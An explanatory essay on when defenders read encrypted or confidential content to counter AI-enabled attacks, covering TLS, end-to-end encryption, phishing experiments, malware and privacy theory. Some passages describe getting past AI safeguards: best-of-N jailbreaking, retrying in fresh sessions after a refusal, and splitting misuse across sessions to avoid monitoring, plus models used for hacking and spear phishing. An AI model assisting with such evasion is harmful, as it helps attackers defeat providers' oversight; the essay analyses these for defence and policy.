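# Reading private content to defend against AI-enabled attacks

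## What encryption hides and who can still read it

Encryption makes data unreadable to anyone without the right key. It protects web browsing, online banking and the private messages of billions of people, and it protects attackers equally well. Some attackers now use AI to commit fraud and break into computer systems. Some defences against them work by reading content that encryption, or a promise of confidentiality, would otherwise keep private.

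Such reading happens mainly in three places. A bank decrypts employees' web traffic at the edge of its network so that software can look for malware coming in and customer records going out. A messaging app on a phone compares a photo with fingerprints of known illegal images just before encrypting and sending it. An AI company stores customers' prompts and its model's answers to look for hackers who spread their work over many sessions. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has done this for its most capable models since 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets the storage period at 30 days and applies it even to organisations that had zero data retention, a contract term under which an AI company does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after answering.

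In all of these cases, software reads the content even when the cryptography is sound, because encryption protects data between two endpoints and each arrangement puts that software at one of them.

### How a secure web connection starts

The Transport Layer Security (TLS) protocol encrypts traffic between a browser or app and a server. The current standard, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), is meant to let the browser verify that it has reached the right server, keep the data visible only to the endpoints, and reveal any tampering on the way. These properties should hold even if an attacker controls the whole network in between.

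A connection begins with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on keys. The classic method is the Diffie-Hellman exchange. Both sides know a public number g and a large prime p. The browser picks a secret number a and sends g^a mod p, the remainder after dividing g^a by p. The server picks a secret number b and sends g^b mod p. Each side raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, modulo p, and both get g^(ab) mod p. An eavesdropper who sees both transmitted numbers has no practical way to work out this result. Most connections today use a version of this exchange based on elliptic curves, which needs shorter keys. The two sides derive session keys from the shared result and use them to encrypt everything that follows.

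A connection has forward secrecy if both sides use fresh secrets for it and delete them afterwards. Someone who records the traffic today and steals the server's long-term key next year still cannot decrypt the recording.

The exchange by itself does not establish who is at the other end. To prove its identity, the server sends a certificate, a signed document that ties a domain name to a public key, and signs a record of the handshake with the matching private key. The browser follows the signatures on the certificate up to a root, a certificate authority on a list that comes with the operating system or the browser. It also checks that the certificate covers the right domain and has not expired or been revoked.

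Anyone who can add a root to a computer's list of trusted roots can vouch for any website to that computer. An employer that manages its employees' laptops can do this, which is how the bank can read its staff's encrypted traffic. A company working for the website may also be able to read the traffic. De Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot (2020), in *A survey and analysis of TLS interception mechanisms and motivations*, point out that many websites sit behind a content delivery network, a company that serves copies of a site from machines near its visitors. The site commonly gives that company its private key, or lets it obtain certificates for the domain, so the visitor's encrypted connection ends at the delivery company, which can read all of it.

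### One message under two kinds of encryption

Suppose Ana sends Ben the message "the transfer is approved" through a chat service. The message seems to go straight from Ana to Ben, but it always passes through the platform (Knodel, Fábrega et al., 2024, *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*).

If the service uses only TLS, Ana's phone encrypts the message for the service's server. The server decrypts it, and the service can then read, store, search or hand over the text. The server encrypts the message again before sending it to Ben's phone. Other people on a café's Wi-Fi can't read the message on its way to or from the server.

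With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt a message. Ana's phone encrypts the message so that only a secret key on Ben's phone can open it, then sends it through TLS as before. The server removes the TLS layer, leaving scrambled text with a delivery address. It passes the text on, and Ben's phone decrypts it. A break-in at the service, a dishonest employee or a government demand would yield only the scrambled text. According to Cryptography Engineering's *WhatsApp Encryption, a Lawsuit, and a Lot of Noise*, these risks, magnified by the app's scale, led WhatsApp's founders to begin adding end-to-end encryption in 2014.

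Formally, encryption must prevent an outsider who knows a message's length and has realistic computing power from guessing any function of its content noticeably better than chance. Knodel and colleagues explain that this rules out learning even the first letter, or whether a certain word appears. It also poses a problem for scanning on the device, because a report of "match" or "no match" is itself a function of the message.

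The guarantee holds only if the app's code is correct, the phone is free of malware, and users look after their keys. Since the platform usually writes the app, users have to trust it to a large extent. In May 2026 the Texas attorney general sued Meta, WhatsApp's owner, alleging that the app lacks the end-to-end encryption Meta has claimed for it. Ars Technica's *Texas AG sues Meta over claims that WhatsApp doesn't provide end-to-end encryption* (2026) puts the number of users at more than 3 billion. There is reason to be cautious about the allegation, because Knodel and colleagues argue that experts examine popular apps closely enough that secret copying of messages would be hard to hide from them, though an average user would never notice.

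### Content and metadata

Everything above concerns content, meaning the words, photo or file being sent. Metadata is the other information about a communication, such as who communicated, when, how much and with which server. Encryption protects metadata far less than content, and the four parties that handle a communication see very different amounts of each.

| Who | Content by default | Metadata by default |
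|---|---|---|
| Network (Wi-Fi owner, internet provider, employer that does not decrypt) | None on TLS connections | Site name, internet addresses, timing, amount of data |
| User's device | Everything, before encryption and after decryption | Contacts, order of conversations, time of last activity |
| Message service | None in end-to-end encrypted chats, everything in others | Sender, recipient, timing, approximate size |
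| AI company | Every prompt and output while the model works on it | Account, timing, and often device type, language and region |

When a browser opens a connection, it sends the site name (first row) in plain text, because one server may host many sites. In *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, Rescorla, Oku and colleagues call this perhaps the most sensitive information that TLS 1.3 leaves unencrypted, and they specify an extension to encrypt it. With the extension, the browser encrypts its real greeting and sends it inside an outer one that contains harmless values. An observer can then see which hosting provider the browser contacted, but not which of the provider's sites. The browser's lookup of the site's address, and the address itself, can still reveal the site unless they are protected separately.

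Message services can also learn more than the table suggests. WhatsApp lets businesses use Meta's AI to help answer customers, and Meta then receives those chats. WhatsApp's *About end-to-end encryption* states that the app labels such chats and does not count them as end-to-end encrypted. Cloud backups may also lack encryption by default. *Innovating Augmented Reality Security* (2025) describes how an analyst can work out a person's social circle and daily routine from metadata alone. Services can be designed to collect less. *Ember* (2026) describes a messaging system that avoids third-party notification services and has no central servers, so no operator can watch everyone's contacts. However, the paper states that an observer of the network may still infer who is talking to whom.

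No entry in the AI company's row is "none" because a model cannot answer a prompt it cannot process. TLS protects the prompt on its way to the company, whose computers then work on the readable text. Zero data retention limits what the company keeps afterwards. A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose contents its operator cannot read and whose code others can verify. It can keep the operator from reading the text even during processing.

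### Three ways content becomes readable

A third party can access encrypted content by weakening the keys or ciphers, adding an endpoint in the middle, or reading the content somewhere that already holds the plaintext.

Network monitoring was once easier because older versions of TLS let a server protect its connections with one long-term key. A monitoring device with a copy of that key could quietly decrypt all of them, including old recordings. TLS 1.3 removed those methods. De Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot recount that the banking industry responded by promoting Enterprise TLS, a rival standard that made interception easier, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed. In Enterprise TLS, the server reuses the same key share so that a monitoring device can hold the secret half. The July 2026 revision of TLS 1.3 forbids reusing a key share between connections.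 The objection to such keys is that anyone who steals one can decrypt everything the bank can. Weak ciphers also expose traffic to attackers, and TLS 1.3 bars any with a strength below 112 bits, so breaking a permitted cipher should take at least around 2^112 steps.

Adding an endpoint lets another party read the content without weakening the ciphers. In TLS interception, the browser makes a properly encrypted connection to a machine in the middle, which decrypts the traffic, inspects it and makes a second encrypted connection to the real site. A messaging service could do something comparable by silently adding an extra member to a chat.

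The last route changes neither the ciphers nor the endpoints. Ana's photo is readable on the phone because she took it there, and the AI company can read her prompt because she sent it there. Knodel and colleagues compare end-to-end encryption to a sealed letter, because no seal can stop a friend from showing the letter to others once it is open. They add that the comparison fails in an important way, because a friend has to decide to show the letter, while a provider can set up a phone to pass on messages automatically. Spyware also reads messages on the phone.

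### Checking at once and checking later

Inline inspection automatically checks content while it is in transit or being processed, and can block it. The bank's software can stop a download, the phone can hold back a photo, and the AI company can cut off an answer. Reviewing stored data happens after the fact, so it cannot prevent the first harm, but it can compare many events.

Older inline inspection tools mostly check content against lists of known malicious addresses, keywords, and fingerprints of previously identified files. An AI classifier, a model that assigns content to a category such as phishing or not phishing, can assess a message nobody has seen before, and a large language model can process a whole conversation and estimate what its author is trying to do. Both produce estimates, which can be wrong in ways that an exact match against a list seldom is. A phone can run only smaller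 and weaker models than a server can, so defenders who want better detection tend to move content off the device.

Even a very good inline check can miss attacks that become visible only when requests are compared. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. Each variation may look like a single odd prompt. Stolen login details pose a similar problem, because a request can be harmless in itself and suspicious only against the account's usual behaviour. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) concludes that analysing each interaction and then discarding it is not enough. The company is explaining its own policy here, and although it makes a good case that such attacks exist, it doesn't count them, so it provides little evidence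 of how common they are.

A month of stored prompts can be stolen, subpoenaed or misused. Anthropic limits human reading to a small group of approved reviewers, for example after an automated system has flagged a conversation, and logs every access. Many regulated firms still found retention hard to accept. Under the newer arrangement, which Anthropic announced in September 2026, customers can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send any flags to the customer's staff. *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (Europa Press, 2026) reported in late November that the first customers had the new arrangement, and *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) treated it as a retreat from the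 June rule. The arrangement changes who guards the data, but software still reads all of it.

### The argument for reading private content

Banks, child-protection agencies and AI companies defend these practices in different terms, but the reasoning has a common shape:

1. Some AI-enabled attacks show only in content.
2. Defenders can reach that content only by reading what is otherwise private.
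3. Automated reading finds the attacks with tolerable error.
4. The reading does not create harm comparable to the harm it prevents.
5. Nothing less intrusive does nearly as well.

Therefore regulators should accept such reading, or require it.

The conclusion needs all five premises, so a critic has to refute only one. The argument roughly follows the legal test of proportionality, under which a measure limiting a right must be suitable, necessary and not excessive for its aim. Much of the disagreement concerns the fifth premise. De Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot identify 19 situations in which access to unencrypted web traffic is still relevant, from intrusion detection to monitoring certain employees for fraud. They leave open whether these practices justify interception or interception is simply the easiest way to continue them.

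The argument can also succeed in one setting and fail in another. The bank owns the laptops and can tell its staff that it inspects their traffic, whereas the phone belongs to the person whose photo the software checks. The AI company already has the prompt in readable form, so the second premise holds there only in a weaker form. A contract and a promise restrict what the company does with the text, and the added intrusion is mostly that the company keeps the text and looks through it.

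An argument strong enough to show that regulators should accept inspection of private content may be much too weak to show that they should require it. If a regulator accepts inspection, a bank or an AI company is free to do it, and customers who dislike it are free to look for another provider. A requirement would remove that option, even for people who chose a service because it could not read their messages.

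## Which AI-enabled attacks show only in their content

The first two premises of the argument, that some attacks show only in their content and that this content is otherwise private, are not always true of the same attack. A fraudulent email may look harmless except for its wording, but the recipient already has the email and wants the fraud stopped.

Defenders can also use evidence outside the content, such as the origin of a message or connection (such as a web domain registered yesterday), the behaviour of a program (a text editor that opens connections at night) and the history of an account (a new account that writes to 500 strangers). Eight threats compare as follows.

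| Threat | Signals in the content | Signals elsewhere | Who already holds readable content | Does defence need otherwise private content? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated break-ins | Malicious input to a server | Bursts of probing, strange programs | The organisation under attack | No |
| AI-written phishing | Request, cover story, link | Sender's domain and history | Recipient; also mail provider or employer, except in end-to-end encrypted apps | Rarely |
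| Cloned websites | Copied design, page code | Address, age of the domain | Anyone who opens the page | Rarely |
| Malware that collects orders from an AI service | Scrambled commands | Which program makes the connection | The infected machine | No |
| Malware that sends prompts to a model | Prompts and generated code | Which program makes the connection | AI company, infected machine | Rarely |
| Cloned-voice calls | Voice, request | Phone number, unusual payment | The person called | No |
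| Newly generated child abuse images | The image itself | User reports, links between accounts | Sender and recipient; also the service, except in end-to-end encrypted apps | Often |
| Attackers' prompts to a hosted model | Requests, above all when compared | Account, payment, timing | AI company | Yes, but the company already has it |

### Break-ins with no message to read

On 24 November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber defence agency, reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that attackers connect software that security teams use to test defences to a cheap open model or to illegally resold access to a commercial one. The software looks for flaws in everything an organisation exposes to the internet and tries to exploit them in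 quick succession. Some victims suffered outages, and others had intruders in their systems.

None of the flaws was new. The NCSC judged that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, and that attacks at this speed leave many traces for defenders to track. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, described a typical case at a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked a model to find a way in. Within 90 minutes the model had found and exploited a SQL injection flaw, an old kind of mistake where a website passes a visitor's input to its database as commands. Defenders can catch this without opening private messages, because the malicious input arrives at the organisation's own server, which has to decrypt it anyway.

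According to Verizon's annual breach report, as cited by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting software flaws, up from 20% a year earlier. This was a more common starting point than stolen login details.

The NCSC can count only attacks that somebody noticed, so its sample probably leans towards attacks that are easy to detect. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency warned detection may get harder if developers design future tools for stealth. On 1 December the NCSC described a significant step up in capability, after two models solved the hardest hacking test of the AI Security Institute, the UK body that evaluates advanced models. The agency advised exposing less to the internet and patching within hours (KBY Technologies, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, 2026), neither of which involves reading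 anyone's content.

AI also weakens one of the older reasons for inspecting content, which is to find files that match the fingerprints of known malware. Analysts told CyberScoop that hackers increasingly build new malware for each victim. A file that exists only once won't match any known fingerprint, even if defenders decrypt the traffic that carries it, so they have to watch what the program does.

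### How well AI-written phishing works

A phishing message tricks its recipient into opening a malicious link, giving away a password or sending money. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one person. Tailoring used to take so much labour that spear phishing stayed rare, and the main worry about AI is that it removes this labour. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), an early field test covering about 9,000 employees of a large university, found that AI-written emails posing as internal mail worked about as well as versions by professional writers. However, these emails were not tailored to individuals.

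Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, sent emails to 101 people in four groups. In the control group, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI system researched and wrote alone, and 56% for emails the system produced with human help. Each group had only roughly 25 people, so one click moves a rate by about four percentage points and the study can't rank the three kinds of tailored email. Their gap to the control group, however, is far too large to be due to chance.

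AI did less well in a much larger experiment. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested 7,741 staff of a German university as part of its regular security training. The researchers' program searched the web for each email address and found public information on about half the staff. Open models running on the researchers' own computers condensed the results into a profile, picked a plausible fake sender and wrote the email. A senior researcher wrote to a further 100 people, spending five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing. Everyone else got a generic email.

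The AI-tailored emails drew clicks from 10.0% of recipients and the hand-tailored ones from 24.2%. Generic emails drew 3.7% when AI wrote them and 4.1% when people did. Tailoring by AI cost about $0.03 an email, so a criminal could accept the lower click rate and write to more people. The gain from AI tailoring is probably smaller than the near tripling that Czybik and colleagues report, because they sent tailored emails only to people with a presence on the web. In small control groups of such people, generic emails drew between 3.3% and 7.6%. The rate for hand-tailored emails is based on only 24 clicks among 99 delivered emails. The university had also warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered every rate.

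*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much personal detail helps make emails persuasive. In 1,436 ratings, 180 working adults in the US judged emails written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. When an email mentioned only the person's workplace, participants chose "open the link" 31.9% of the time. This rose to 43.0% when the email also included their name, job, duties, a colleague and a shared project. Participants knew the emails were fake and only said what they would do, so these figures are useful for comparing emails but are poor evidence of how many people would click in real life. Wrong details could backfire, as when one participant became suspicious of an email about lesson plans because their job didn't involve any.

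### Whether it matters that AI wrote the message

All of these experiments tested people, not filters. Czybik and colleagues put their sending server on the university's list of approved senders so that the spam filter would let every email through. The evidence on filters is thinner and mixed. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes an earlier detector, trained only on classic phishing and harmless mail, that reached an F1 score of 91% on 333 AI-written spear-phishing emails. The F1 score combines the share of flagged emails that are phishing with the share of phishing emails that the detector catches. By contrast, *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites work in which both the filters in email applications and detectors based on language models performed poorly once AI agents had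 rephrased the attack.

The two findings are compatible. Phishing emails have to ask for something, and a detector that has learned what criminals ask for can recognise the request whether a person or an AI wrote it. An attacker who keeps rewording a message until it passes can still defeat that detector. A filter that looked for signs of AI authorship would do worse, because many honest people now write their email with AI. Participants in Francia and colleagues' survey mostly judged emails on things other than signs of AI authorship. Of 161 comments on what an email asked the reader to do, 76% gave the request as a reason for suspicion. Of 62 comments on the channel, 58 gave it as a reason for suspicion, for instance because a real colleague would have used the office chat.

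AI authorship matters mainly because it makes unique emails cheap to write. One reported email has long helped filters block thousands of copies, but when each email costs three cents to write from scratch, there may be no copies to block. Varying the sender's origin costs more. Czybik and colleagues assumed that an attacker would reuse sender domains across victims to avoid registering too many, and they sorted their own fake senders into five categories with one or more domains each. Their 3,310 individually written emails therefore shared a small set of sender domains, which a mail server could notice without reading the emails' content.

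### One message sent three ways

Suppose a program finds a web page that lists Ben as a speaker at a conference in May. A model posing as the conference office writes him a friendly note, asking him to confirm his travel refund by signing in through a link. The link leads to a copy of his employer's login page. The cases below all use this note but differ in the defender's position.

If the note arrives by company mail, software on the employer's mail server can read it without intercepting anything, because TLS ends there. The software can check the age of the sender's domain, whether that domain also wrote to forty of Ben's colleagues, and where the link goes. It can also assess the request. If one colleague reports a similar note, the security team can remove every email from that domain, even if the wording differs. The employer needs no new access, although staff may object to how it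 uses the access it has.

**By ordinary webmail.** Now the note goes to Ben's private account, and he opens it on his work laptop. His mail provider holds the text, so it can run the same checks and also compare mail across all its customers. The employer has only a TLS connection to the provider. It could read the note only by intercepting TLS, which would also expose whatever else Ben opens in his private mailbox. But if Ben clicks the link, his browser must contact the fake site, and the company's network can block a suspicious address. Even if the block failed, a login method that works only on the genuine site would give the thief nothing useful.

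If the note comes through an **end-to-end encrypted app**, the service carries only scrambled text. It may still know that the sending account is two days old, has written to 300 people who never replied, and has drawn many complaints, which is enough to suspend the account. But it cannot see that the note asks Ben to sign in somewhere, or test the link. Ben's phone can do both, and it can warn him without telling anyone else. He can also report the chat and choose to pass on its text.

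The encrypted app is hardest to defend when the criminal writes only to Ben, from an established account stolen from someone he knows. The account's history then looks normal, and the content may be the only sign of the attack. User reports are not dependable either. Among the participants in Francia and colleagues' survey who would not click, the share who would report the email fell from 37% at the lowest level of personal detail to 28% at the highest. Even so, the missing defence is a check that protects Ben on his own device, and defending against phishing does not require sending the result to the service or the police.

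### Cloned websites and cloned voices

A cloned login page looks like the original, so its appearance alone doesn't show that it is fake. A bank's design is suspicious when it appears at an address that doesn't belong to the bank. Anyone with the link can usually open the page, so a security company can read it without invading anyone's privacy.

The practical obstacle is cloaking, in which the attacker's site detects a scanner and shows it a harmless version. The site may, for example, wait for a real mouse click before showing its harmful content. *Client-Side Zero-Shot LLM Inference for Comprehensive In-Browser URL Analysis* (Cohen, 2025) therefore moves the check into the visitor's own browser. The software parses the page's code, runs the page in an isolated frame while recording its behaviour, and gives the results and the visible text to a small language model on the same computer.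 Cohen also notes that privacy does matter when an address contains a private access token or the page sits behind a login, because sending such material to an outside company would expose it, whereas local analysis keeps it on the visitor's computer.

In a cloned-voice call, software imitates someone the victim knows. One participant in the email survey distrusted a message because the company would have phoned about such a matter, and an attacker can make that call with a cloned voice. The audio may contain traces of synthesis, and an urgent demand for money is suspicious in any voice. But the victim hears the whole call and can hang up and call the real person on a known number. The bank may also notice a large payment to a new recipient. People who want software to listen for fraud can run it on their own phones, so the phone company doesn't have to monitor everyone's calls, a practice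 that wiretapping laws generally restrict.

### Malware that uses an AI service

Malware on a company's computers needs a way to receive commands, and defenders try to detect that connection. In July 2025 Microsoft (2025) investigated an intrusion in which the attackers had been inside an organisation for several months. One of their tools, which Microsoft named SesameOp, used OpenAI's service as a dead drop. The attackers left commands in an OpenAI account, and the malware collected them, ran them and posted the results back to the same account. It never used an AI model. The attackers used the service to hide their traffic, because its address is reputable and ordinary software also contacts it.

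Decrypting the organisation's traffic would have revealed little, because the attackers had separately encrypted the commands and results beneath the TLS layer. An inspector who removed TLS could have noticed some odd labels and requests, but could not have read the commands. Microsoft's team found the malware because programming tools on the infected machines were loading unusual libraries. To find similar cases, Microsoft suggests listing which programs on which devices contact OpenAI's address. An obscure utility that connects every day deserves a closer look than a browser does. Microsoft's security software can collect this information without decrypting any connection.

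OpenAI lawfully held the stored material on its own servers, but this did not lead to early detection, partly because the data was scrambled and partly because the account did so little. The joint review found only limited requests to the service. OpenAI disabled the account after Microsoft shared its findings.

Malware can also send real prompts to a commercial model and run the code that comes back. The AI company may recognise what the prompts are for. The victim's best evidence is still that an unexpected program contacts an AI service and the machine then behaves strangely.

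### Images that neither side will report

Newly generated child abuse images make a much stronger case for reading private content than phishing does. Services find known images with a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. A newly generated image has no fingerprint on any list, so a person or a classifier has to examine the picture itself to recognise it. An offender with an image generator can also produce new pictures faster than anyone can add their fingerprints.

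A phishing message also has a victim at one end who would like help, whereas two people who willingly exchange abuse images both want to keep the exchange secret. Other evidence sometimes exists, as when a user reports an account, police seize one member's phone and identify the rest of a group, or payments connect buyers with a seller. But two careful people in an end-to-end encrypted chat may leave no such evidence. Both premises then hold, because the offence shows in the content and nobody with access to it is willing to act. The case for scanning also depends on whether a classifier can tell such images from innocent ones with few enough mistakes.

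A company that runs an image generator on its own servers receives the request and produces the image, so it can check both without reading anyone's messages. It can't do this when the offender runs an open model at home.

### Misuse spread over many sessions

Attackers' prompts can reveal a crime before there is a victim. Insurance Business' *Anthropic AI used in state backed hacking* reports Anthropic's disclosure that a group it linked to the Chinese state used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to find vulnerabilities and collect login details. Such requests may show what an attacker intends, but people who test systems with the owner's permission often use the same words. The prompt seldom proves whether the owner agreed, and facts about the account, such as a verified employer, may be better evidence.

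Spreading an attack over several sessions makes each request look more innocent. Suppose a customer asks on Monday for a script that lists the machines on a network, on Tuesday for a tool that copies recently changed files, and on Thursday for code that uploads an archive in small pieces overnight. A system administrator might ask for any of these. Together they could be parts of either a backup system or a data theft. A record of only times and volumes would not distinguish this customer from thousands of others. Someone has to compare the text of the requests, which is the strongest reason for AI companies to monitor across sessions.

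A company can detect some misuse across sessions without storing text, though. Loui says that attackers can respond to a refusal by starting a new session and trying again, and that this has worked well enough for many of them. A running count of refusals for each account would reveal a customer who does this fifty times in an evening, even if the company deleted every prompt after answering. The count would miss someone who divides a job into pieces that no model would refuse, or who spreads it over many accounts. It would also mislead when an illegal reseller puts many buyers behind one account, because the account's history then combines many people's activity.

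External signals about the attacker are also getting weaker. Mishcon de Reya argues, based on Anthropic's misuse reports, that the number of techniques and tools an attacker uses no longer indicates how dangerous that attacker is. A beginner with a capable model can now carry out an attack that once required an expert. If so, what people ask a model to do becomes relatively more informative.

Reading customers' prompts helps only if the attacker uses a hosted model. Czybik and colleagues ran the research and writing for their tailored emails on their own hardware because they assumed that a careful criminal would avoid cloud services, so no AI company held the prompts. The NCSC also lists cheap open models among the tools behind the recent rise in attacks. Reading prompts can therefore stop attackers who need a hosted model's extra ability, or who are careless, but not those for whom an open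 model is good enough.

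## What privacy is lost when software does the reading

The fourth premise of the argument for reading private content is that the reading does far less harm than it prevents. At the bank, on the phone and at the AI company, software does most of the reading, and people see only a small part of what it processes. If a program checks a message and clears it, no person has read it. People have long disagreed about whether the message's author still loses some privacy, and the answer affects how much harm the reading does.

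### The argument that sifting by machine is harmless

In December 2005 Americans learned that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, had been monitoring people inside the country outside the framework of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the law that governs such monitoring. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, defended this kind of programme in a newspaper article. Posner (2005), in *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis*, argued that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy". The reasoning has four steps:

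1. Reading a message invades its author's privacy only if somebody becomes aware of what it contains.
2. A computer is not a sentient being, so it is aware of nothing.
3. Sifting by computer therefore invades nobody's privacy.
4. Sifting also picks out the few messages that may matter, so intelligence officers never read most private data.

Posner's conclusion depends on an opening step that he left unstated. He accepts one valid reason to forbid officers themselves from reading messages, which is the fear that an administration might use them to blackmail or intimidate its political enemies. He thought this danger remote because American officials leak so much that the press would soon expose such abuse. This may reassure an opposition politician, but newspapers have little reason to investigate when a manager reads one employee's flagged email.

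Later writers defended similar positions for different reasons. City Journal's *Talking Sense on Spying* objects to treating bulk interception by computer as "surveillance" under the 1978 Act. *Automation and the Fourth Amendment* also concludes that exposure to automated systems alone does not reduce privacy, but uses this to argue for more legal protection. It criticizes courts for treating an automated internet system like a human listener, and so treating whatever people type into it as already disclosed. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, which deals with a newer surveillance law, proposes human observability as the threshold for judging automated searches.

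According to CIO's *Judge*, Posner later argued that Congress should limit what the NSA does with data, for example by stopping it from passing on evidence of minor crimes, but should not limit what the agency collects and searches.

### Access, control and power

Whether the opening step is true depends on what privacy is. On the access account, people lose privacy when someone else actually obtains information about them, while on the control account they lose it when they can no longer decide who obtains it. If a landlord secretly copies a tenant's key but never uses it, nobody has seen inside the flat, so on the access account the tenant is at risk but has lost no privacy. On the control account the tenant has already lost some privacy, because the landlord now decides whether to come in.

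Posner's position depends on the access account. The control account better fits the common reaction to the copied key. But it implies that anyone whose phone a skilled hacker could break into has already lost privacy, even if no hacker ever tries, which seems too strong.

A critic can object to machine reading without settling this, because the fourth premise is about harm in general. Software can block an email or close an account without any person reading the text, and the author bears the consequences. The operator also gains power over the author, because it can later decide to look at what it has stored, and the author knows this and cannot prevent it. Schneier on Security's *Surveillance by Algorithm* rejects the idea that monitoring matters only once a person sees the data. Its example is GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, which had collected millions of webcam images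 from innocent Yahoo users.

Advances in AI weaken the argument that software doesn't invade privacy because it isn't sentient. The programs that Posner described searched for names, addresses and phone numbers. A language model can infer from a few messages that the writer is pregnant, in debt or looking for another job, and can write this down for someone else to read. An essay published by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argues that an eavesdropper's intelligence matters because it determines the quality of the information flagged or kept. Even if the software is unaware of what it processes, a person who reads its summary learns much of what they would have learned from the messages.

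Agencies and companies scan for suspects so that they can act on what the software flags, and that usually means sending it to a person. Any scanned message therefore has some chance of being read by someone. Even with a false positive rate of 0.1%, software would flag 1,000 of every million harmless messages.

### One message and five elements

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers a third account, contextual integrity, in which privacy depends on whether information moves in a way that fits the setting where people shared it. A patient expects a doctor to discuss test results with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified*, set out the theory's five elements of an information flow:

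- the sender
- the recipient
- the subject, meaning the person the information is about
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition under which the information moves, such as consent, confidentiality or a legal duty

If any element changes, the result is a different flow that needs its own justification.

Suppose Ana writes to a chatbot, "My brother took Mum's savings, and sometimes I want to hurt him." The table adapts the stages that Cheon and colleagues use and ends with a referral to the police, which AI companies sometimes make. At every stage, the information is about Ana, her brother and her mother.

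| Step | Sender and recipient | Type of information | Transmission principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana writes | Ana to the model | Feelings, family matters | To get a reply |
| Software scans | Company to its detection software | The same text | To find danger or rule-breaking |
| An employee reviews | Company to its reviewer | The text and a flag | To decide, by the company's criteria, whether to report |
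| The company passes it on | Company to police | Some or all of the chat, account details | The company's judgement, within the law |
| The police use it | Police to prosecutors and courts | The records received | Criminal proceedings |

On the access account, Ana loses no privacy until the employee reads the chat. Under contextual integrity, the change comes earlier, when the software scans the chat. The scan covers only the words she typed and involves no new person, but it uses those words to assess her. The flag then adds information Ana never supplied, because it marks her as possibly dangerous. That label can also be kept longer than her words. IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* describes one chatbot provider that may keep a flagged conversation for two years and the classifier's scores for seven.

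Whether a change in the flow is a violation depends on the norms of the setting, and chatbots are too new to have settled norms. Cheon and colleagues start from the principle that a company should use a conversation only to produce the reply, and that any other use needs justifying. They acknowledge that this is a normative choice, not a norm they observed among users. They accept scanning and review to prevent abuse if the company discloses their scope and standards, and they set much stricter conditions for telling the authorities. Their principle draws on counselling and private correspondence. Someone who thought a chatbot was more like a public message board, where companies routinely monitor posts, would be more permissive. The theory is useful for finding the step that needs a defence, but it isn't enough to determine whether the defence succeeds.

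For *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 300 US ChatGPT users to judge 30 scenarios each, in which somebody shared their conversations. The scenarios randomly varied the recipient, the purpose and five other factors. Consent, anonymity and the removal of personal details made sharing more acceptable. Participants' judgements didn't detectably depend on whether the recipient was a hospital, a technology company or a government agency, or on whether the purpose was advertising or fighting terrorism. This doesn't fit well with contextual integrity, which treats the recipient as one of the things that matter. Tran and colleagues suggest that participants may object to sharing no matter who receives the data. Every scenario involved sharing with an outside organisation, so the survey doesn't show what people think of software that scans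 a chat and passes nothing on.

### Whether people read and write less freely

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful reading or speech because they fear the consequences of being watched. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) looked for one in Wikipedia traffic after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the extent of NSA surveillance online. The study covered 48 English articles matching terms on a US government list of terrorism keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "car bomb". Together the articles drew 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014.

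Comparing averages before and after the news would mix any effect with trends that already existed. Penney therefore fitted a model of this form to the 32 monthly totals:

views = a + b × month + c × after + d × months since June 2013

Here "after" is 0 before the revelations and 1 afterwards, so c measures a sudden jump or drop and d measures a change in the trend. In the model, monthly views dropped immediately by about 995,000, more than 30% of the May 2013 level. Two wars in Gaza had greatly increased traffic to the article on Hamas, and without that article the drop was just under 25%. Monthly views had been rising by about 41,000 each month before the revelations, and afterwards they fell by about 26,000 each month.

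Some of the drop had other causes, because views of all English Wikipedia articles fell by 15% at the same time. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) notes that Penney counted only desktop views of the sensitive articles, while readers were moving to phones. The 15% figure covers all devices, so the remaining ten percentage points may overstate the effect. However, the move to phones was gradual and doesn't easily explain a sudden drop. Penney found no statistically significant drop in a comparison group of 34 articles on infrastructure, such as bridges and port authorities.

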